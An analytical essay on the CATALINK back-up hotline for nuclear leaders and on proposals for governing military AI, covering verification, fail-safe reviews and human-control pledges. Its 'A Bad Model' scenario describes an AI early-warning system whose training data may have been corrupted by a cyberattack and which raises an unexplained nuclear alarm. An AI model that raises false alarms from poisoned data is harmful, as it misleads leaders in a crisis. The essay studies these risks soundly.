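The 2019 Stanford workshop started from the fear that leaders might want to talk but have no working line of communication. In the workshop's report, the Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security expect warning and communication systems to be among the first targets in a war, because armies fight badly when they can't communicate. Paul Bracken of Yale University told the workshop that armed forces fully expect to attack enemy communications but do not plan for how such attacks might escalate the war. An attack meant to win a conventional battle could therefore prevent leaders from talking to each other to stop the fighting.

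Communication links can fail even if nobody deliberately attacks them. A nuclear explosion or a solar storm can block high-frequency radio for hours, and a surge in messages can overwhelm the links that survive. Even after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were small by nuclear standards, communications broke down aboard the US president's plane. The existing hotline between Washington and Moscow has a chance of working during a nuclear war only if both sides spare each other's capitals, as the future US defence secretary Ashton Carter pointed out in 1987.

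### CATALINK part by part

The workshop proposed CATALINK, a back-up hotline that would supplement existing ones and provide a link where none exists. Its name combines "cataclysm" and "link". The idea came from Eric Grosse, a former head of security engineering at Google, who argued that complexity is the enemy of security. Each extra component can introduce a fault or a hidden weakness.

The leader's device, called the Puck, would be a very basic computer for sending short encrypted texts and possibly images or voice. The organisers compare it to a two-way pager from the 1990s. Anyone could inspect its software and hardware designs. The processor would use RISC-V, a publicly available set of basic computer instructions, so each country could have its chips made in a factory it trusted. The core of the operating system would be seL4, which has a mathematical proof that its code does what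 its designers specified. Users would meet in advance to exchange secret keys, and each sender could choose an encryption method, so nobody would have to rely on an American standard.

The network is called the Resilient Omni-frequency Crisis Communication System, or ROCCS. It would use the internet, satellites, cables and several kinds of radio, depending on what still worked. Its core would be a mesh network, in which every relay can pass messages to others, so that messages can bypass a relay that has been destroyed. The organisers thought ships were the most promising place for the relays. ROCCS would run all the time, partly because unused emergency equipment tends to fail when it is needed. A constant stream of encrypted traffic would also hide when a leader sent a message.

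CATALINK's weak point is speed. Starting the Puck, then writing, sending, decrypting and reading a message would take about ten minutes if the recipient was ready, while a missile fired from nearby can arrive in eight. Messages written and translated in advance could save a lot of time, but CATALINK still seems more useful for calming a crisis before anyone launches, or for ending a war that has begun, than for checking an alarm while missiles may be in the air.

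In one of the report's seven use cases, which shows the conditions the designers had in mind, the United States is fighting Russia, China or North Korea. Satellites and undersea cables are down or unreliable, the atmosphere is disrupting radio, and far more people than usual are trying to communicate. Attackers have compromised the networks, perhaps including the hardware, and the organisations that run them are in chaos. The leader also distrusts whoever controls the official system, because the government is split or the line depends on the adversary's equipment.

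CATALINK addresses most of these problems. Short texts need little capacity, ROCCS can switch routes, and a leader can use a Puck without going through the communications staff. But if the government has split, the Puck can confirm only who sent a message, not whether the armed forces still obey that person.

The organisers think CATALINK is necessary in four of the seven cases, and networks are badly compromised in all four. They do not list a case in which satellites fail and demand is very high but the networks remain secure. Their main concern is therefore sabotage, which is also why they care so much about open designs.

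### Four scenarios, and what AI does in them

Participants tested the idea on four imaginary crises.

| Scenario | Crisis | Part played by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Kinetic Escalation | US and Chinese forces clash in the Taiwan Strait, sinking a US frigate and two Chinese submarines. Both leaders want to negotiate, but neither wants to look weak by calling first. | Automated response systems based on machine learning appear to have helped start the fighting. |
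| Red Sky in Morning | North Korea puts its forces on their highest alert without explanation and stops answering messages. | Minor. Analytical tools exist, but secrecy and the tools' opacity prevent states from using them together. |
| A Bad Model | A NATO aircraft accidentally fires missiles that hit Russian batteries in Kaliningrad. | Central. A US early-warning system that relies on AI reports a growing chance of a Russian nuclear attack. |
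| The Hunt is On | Terrorists may have hidden dirty bombs, which spread radioactive material, in several capitals. | None. |

A summary elsewhere in the report describes "A Bad Model" as a crisis in which people suspect that an AI error caused the military action. In the full scenario, AI has no stated role in the accidental launch, and the suspected error comes later, in the warning system. Private companies suggest that a past Russian cyberattack may have corrupted the system's training data, and its engineers can't work out why it is raising the alarm. Russia has put forces in the region on alert, so the warning might be partly true.

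In this scenario, a hotline would help NATO tell Moscow that the launch was an accident and send evidence, such as data from the aircraft's flight recorder. It would help Washington less with the alarm, because Russia would deny that it was about to attack whether or not that was true, and Russia is also the country suspected of sabotaging the system. The scenario also calls for a line between operational commanders, but the first version of CATALINK would connect only national leaders.

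### Objections

Some critics wanted to keep CATALINK entirely separate from NC3, which in their view covers only a state's control of its own weapons. The organisers reply that NC3 has no agreed definition and that each country's system depends on what the others do. The second point is fair in a crisis, since one side's sensors can pick up the other side's alert. But treating CATALINK as part of NC3 may make governments less willing to accept a foreign design, because they guard NC3 more closely than almost anything else they own.

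Paul Davis, who supplied the project's table of use cases, argued that short decision times are a policy choice. His argument appears only in a footnote, and the organisers do not answer it. It deserved more space, because a leader who planned to launch on warning might have to decide before a reply could arrive over CATALINK. *Three Tweets to Midnight* gave the same idea a prominent place among its remedies.

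The hardest problem is trust between adversaries. Open designs and domestically made chips can reassure a government that a Puck has no hidden flaw. The workshop discussed the Advanced Encryption Standard as a precedent. It came out of an open international competition, and the US National Security Agency limited itself to reviewing the work. But leaders can still lie over a secure device, and participants accepted that technology would not settle whether leaders believed each other. Technology also cannot make a leader answer, as in "Red Sky in Morning", where North Korea ignores its hotline with South Korea.

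The organisers proposed regular training and exchanges, so that leaders would be used to the system before they needed it. They also suggested that countries without nuclear weapons, such as Germany, Japan or Switzerland, could promote the project so that it would not look American.

### CATALINK in 2026

The 2020 report estimated that a first prototype would take a year and cost $10 million to $12 million, and that the network would be running after two years with the support of nine to fourteen countries. Technology for Global Security, now the Institute for Security and Technology, has continued the project, but progress has been much slower than planned. The institute's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) still calls CATALINK a "blueprint" and names no government that has agreed to use it. The design now has a third part, the Broker, which connects the Puck to the network. The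 Swiss and German foreign ministries fund the work and back it politically.

On 18 February 2026 the institute held a workshop in Geneva, where Grosse was again among the speakers. Participants worried about deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images made with AI) and wanted cryptographic proof of who had sent each message. The institute gave the example of a Russian prankster who phoned the Polish president, Andrzej Duda, while posing as the UN secretary-general. A good mimic could do this without AI, but the call shows that a familiar voice is poor proof of identity.

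The workshop also included an exercise with four fictional nuclear-armed countries, which began when damage to undersea cables cut internet and military communications. As more systems failed, the players could no longer tell deliberate deception from technical faults. They turned to social media and public speeches, which created new doubts about what to believe. Because the exercise was built around failing communications, it was likely to make a back-up line look valuable, but it was less able to show whether real leaders would use one. David Helvey, a former Pentagon official, told the workshop that even the most resilient military line will fail if one side hesitates to respond, and that such a line needs people who already know each other and have the authority to speak.

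## Recommendations on military AI and how the work was received

The UN workshop on military AI produced a list of general measures, rather than a design like the one from the Stanford workshop on hotlines two months later. The summary published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs describes most of the measures in only a phrase each. They apply to military AI as a whole, and none mentions nuclear weapons, although participants debated whether an attacker could use AI to corrupt nuclear early warning.

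### What the workshop proposed

Sisson's summary discusses problems and remedies in separate passages, so some of the pairings below are inferences.

| Proposal | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| Common terms for industry, governments and diplomats | Even "autonomy" means different things to different people, which makes it hard to legislate or negotiate. |
| Test protocols for industry and government | Competition tempts states and companies to field systems without enough testing. |
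| Good programming practice across the industry | Errors in a complex system can go unnoticed, and civilian developers build much of the technology. |
| Government openness about new AI capabilities | States hide their progress, which makes their rivals suspicious. |
| Confidence-building measures | One state's new capability looks like a threat to another, which responds in kind. |
| Better training for technologists, officials and soldiers | Engineers know too little about international relations, and officials know too little about how AI works. |
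| Private companies on weapons-review committees | The people who approve a weapon may not understand its software. |

Testing most directly addresses the failures Scharre describes, but it would help least with nuclear warning, because a testing protocol can't supply the missing data on real attacks.

The most unusual idea is to put companies on weapons-review committees. Governments use such reviews to check that a new weapon is lawful, and a company often knows better than officials what its software will do. But the company also wants to sell the software, and the summary doesn't explain how a committee would handle that conflict of interest. Governments also can't count on every company to take part. *How should militaries use AI?* (2020), an article in a Canadian peace group's magazine, The Ploughshares Monitor, recounts how Google gave up its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon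 programme for analysing drone footage, after thousands of employees protested in 2018.

Common terms and better training are still lacking, though they look easier to achieve because neither needs a treaty. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a 2025 report by Su, Wan and colleagues from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that states still had no shared definition of "human control". On training, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026) that the people building the most advanced AI models generally don't understand nuclear operations, while many nuclear operators and policymakers don't understand advanced AI.

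### Alarmism and existing law

According to Sisson's summary, the risks of military AI "are not small", but it is important not to be alarmist about them. Sisson doesn't identify any claim that participants thought was exaggerated, but the danger from lone actors may be one. It worried participants less than an arms race between states because individuals can't use AI tools on a large scale. Participants also wanted more attention to the benefits, such as sparing people dangerous jobs and making armed forces' capabilities and intentions clearer in peacekeeping.

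The warning makes more sense alongside Spindel's argument that a state might put its missiles on alert in response to a capability its rival doesn't have. Experts who exaggerate how well AI can find submarines make that mistake more likely.

Participants disagreed about whether existing international law is sufficient. Some doubted that it could govern every military use of AI, and worried that applying current rules to the technology might have unintended consequences. The summary gives no examples, but questions in the Chinese paper in the same volume suggest some possibilities. One question is whether to ask a commander to activate a machine because it can respond faster than a person. If lawyers came to treat the faster response as a duty, armed forces would face legal pressure to automate. Another is how to tell whether an attack is imminent. A government might claim self-defence based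 on an AI forecast that nobody else could check.

Participants generally agreed that no single approach would be enough. They expected that the world would need self-regulation, confidence-building measures and intergovernmental action, and they saw the UN as a useful place to discuss them.

### What the three papers recommended

Spindel describes a split among the commissioned authors, though the papers themselves divide rather differently. In her account, Scharre and Kozyulin are unsure whether arms control is feasible but want more research into governance and treaties. Wu is more sceptical, pointing out that more than 40 proposals for AI ethics guidelines already exist, and prefers "more-pragmatic principles".

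Scharre rules out arms control for AI as a whole, which he compares to arms control for industrialisation. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can limit access to nuclear technology, but AI researchers publish their work openly and often let anyone download their models. He thinks limits on particular uses are more realistic. The bans on landmines and cluster munitions work this way, forbidding the weapons but leaving the technology available. His main remedy is for each state to build safer systems, test them better and keep people in overall control. Armed forces have a selfish reason to do this, because a weapon that they lose control of or an enemy can hack is of little use to them.

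Kozyulin is the keenest of the three on international rules. He sees military AI as an improvement to known weapons rather than a new type of weapon, so he thinks traditional arms control measures might still work. His model is the Vienna Document, under which states in Europe, Central Asia and North America exchange data on their conventional forces. He would extend this exchange to weapons that can operate without a crew. States would also share data on demonstrations of new autonomous weapons and give notice of certain military activities.

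This would give each side a rough count of the other's drones but much less information about what the drones could do, because their owner can change the software without changing the count. It would also miss AI inside NC3, where there may be no new weapon to declare.

The Chinese paper expresses scepticism about ethics guidelines but calls a legal framework for military AI "urgently needed". It quotes Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who found that no set of guidelines covered more than 65 percent of what the others proposed. Zeng considered a single worldwide set both difficult and unnecessary, and wanted countries to coordinate their standards instead. The paper describes the obstacle to treaties as political, arguing that the major powers are unlikely to agree on controlling algorithms while relations between them are so poor.

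All three papers cautiously support confidence-building measures, though Spindel's comparison does not mention this. It is the closest the volume comes to a recommendation shared by its American, Russian and Chinese authors.

### The problem of verification

Scharre recognised that software is harder to inspect than ships or missiles, but thought states might find other ways to verify some limits. Lin concludes in his 2025 article for the *Texas National Security Review* that any agreement to limit AI in nuclear command and control would be "fundamentally unverifiable".

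If two nuclear rivals promised not to use AI to hunt for each other's missile submarines, each would gain only if the other kept the promise, so each would need a way to check. In past nuclear arms control, each side could use satellites to watch the other build silos and submarines or test missiles. But AI development happens indoors, and most of it is civilian. Inspectors inside the building would not learn much either, because they would need to see the code actually running, and a determined cheat could disguise its purpose. Machine learning makes checking harder still, because a model stores what it has learned in a vast number of parameters, and people generally can't work out from them what rules the model follows.

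The two rivals would also be giving up something useful in return for a promise they couldn't check. Lin therefore advises states not to rely on mutual agreements and to restrain their own use of AI. In his view a nuclear application is less risky if:

- mistakes would cost little;
- companies already do something similar;
- people have time to review the output;
- there is a clear right answer to check it against;
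- the rest of the system can work without the AI;
- an independent safeguard can limit the damage if the AI fails.

Software that predicts when a missile part will wear out does well on this list, but software that decides whether an attack is under way does badly, since a mistake could be fatal and leaders would have minutes to review it. Lin gives the example of November 1979, when a training tape ended up in an operational US warning computer and caused a false alarm. An AI system that combined all the sensor data would almost certainly have reported a real attack, because a realistic training tape imitates exactly that data. Somebody had to look beyond the sensors to see that the alarm was false.

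Lin says that an application makes more sense the more of these conditions it meets. That is a weak rule for nuclear forces, because an application could meet five of the six and still be unacceptable if a mistake could start a war.

### Rules of conduct

Su and colleagues also think that blanket bans on AI capabilities are unlikely, but they see more room for agreements than Lin does. They suggest, among other things, regulating what armed forces do with AI, and they cite the 1972 US-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea and the 1989 agreement between the two countries on dangerous military activities. Lin's objection has much less force here, because a captain can see that a vessel has come too close whether or not a computer is steering it.

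Such rules work only for behaviour that the other side can observe. The activities that the SIPRI report describes as potentially destabilising include a trial by Australia, Britain and the United States of AI that processes sonar data to track Chinese submarines. China can't see that processing, so a rule against it would have the problem Lin describes.

Su and colleagues also suggest an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems as an example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal", but it doesn't look easy to achieve. They say the ban might have to cover every platform that can carry either conventional or nuclear arms, to stop states from relabelling their weapons, and armed forces want autonomy in many of those platforms for conventional war. Russia would presumably also have to give up or redesign Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone, which the same report lists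 among the systems causing concern.

Their smaller proposals are more realistic. States could publish their policies on AI in nuclear forces, or set up hotlines for incidents involving AI, which the report describes as particularly relevant to India and Pakistan. Neither step requires anyone to inspect software. Governments could also set stricter domestic safety standards for the riskiest systems, as the European Union's AI Act does for civilian ones.

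### Fail-safe reviews

The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US organisation that works to reduce nuclear and biological threats, wants every country with nuclear weapons to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These periodic reviews are comprehensive and independent, and check whether nuclear systems are as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. Su and colleagues cite a US review from 2022 and recommend that any future review consider technical failures of AI models.

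Williams argues that AI may undermine the assumptions behind earlier reviews. Reviewers could once assume that systems would behave largely as their designers intended, that engineers could test them adequately, and that human judgment remained central. That last assumption is less clear if leaders depend on assessments written by AI. She wants governments to find out where they already use AI, not only in command and control but also in areas such as intelligence analysis, targeting and cyber operations.

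A government can review its own forces without trusting anyone else, so this proposal avoids the verification problem. It also fits Scharre's view that building safe systems is the best tool states have. But a secret review would not reassure an adversary, and reviewers will face the same shortage of realistic tests as the engineers did. Horowitz expects North Korea to be among the states most tempted by automation, and it is also among those least likely to invite independent reviewers.

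### Reception of the 2020 volume

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs published the volume and presented it as a "starting point" for discussion. This gave the papers a UN audience but didn't make their recommendations UN policy. The Stimson Center also posted Sisson's summary, and the Stanley Center issued Scharre's paper separately.

A limited search found one independent discussion of the volume, an article in The Ploughshares Monitor that Erin Yantzi wrote as a research intern a few months after the volume came out. The article quotes Spindel on the need for circuit breakers and draws on Scharre's warning about cutting corners in testing. It doesn't mention nuclear weapons, Kozyulin or Wu, and it doesn't assess the recommendations. It also attributes to Sisson several fears that her summary reports as the participants' views.

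The search found no reviews or detailed criticism of the volume, and no evidence that officials used it. However, the search did not cover academic citations thoroughly, so the volume may have had more influence than these results suggest.

Work on confidence-building measures continued. In January 2021, CNAS, the think tank where Scharre worked, published a study of such measures for military AI, including standards for sharing information and notifying other states about AI-enabled systems (CNAS, 2021). The workshop may have influenced the study, but CNAS was already publishing on military AI in 2018, so the resemblance alone doesn't show that it did.

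### What the United States and China have said

Governments have made more progress on keeping humans in control of nuclear use, a promise that isn't on the workshop's list. In 2022 the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. France endorsed similar language that year, and Britain promised to maintain human political control of its weapons.

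In November 2024, presidents Biden and Xi took a joint position on AI and nuclear weapons. According to the Chinese account that Lin quotes, both leaders called for "human control, instead of AI" over decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. The American promise of 2022 is broader because it also covers the information behind the decision.

Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the promise itself. Su and colleagues report that officials from these countries worried it might make a human decision to use nuclear weapons seem legitimate. Their doubts led the United States to leave the promise out of the updated version of its 2023 declaration on military AI.

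There is no evidence that the Stanley Center's project influenced the statement by Biden and Xi, and the American, British and French promises of 2022 are a more obvious precedent. The statement also leaves "human control" undefined, so it does not supply the common terms that the workshop asked for.
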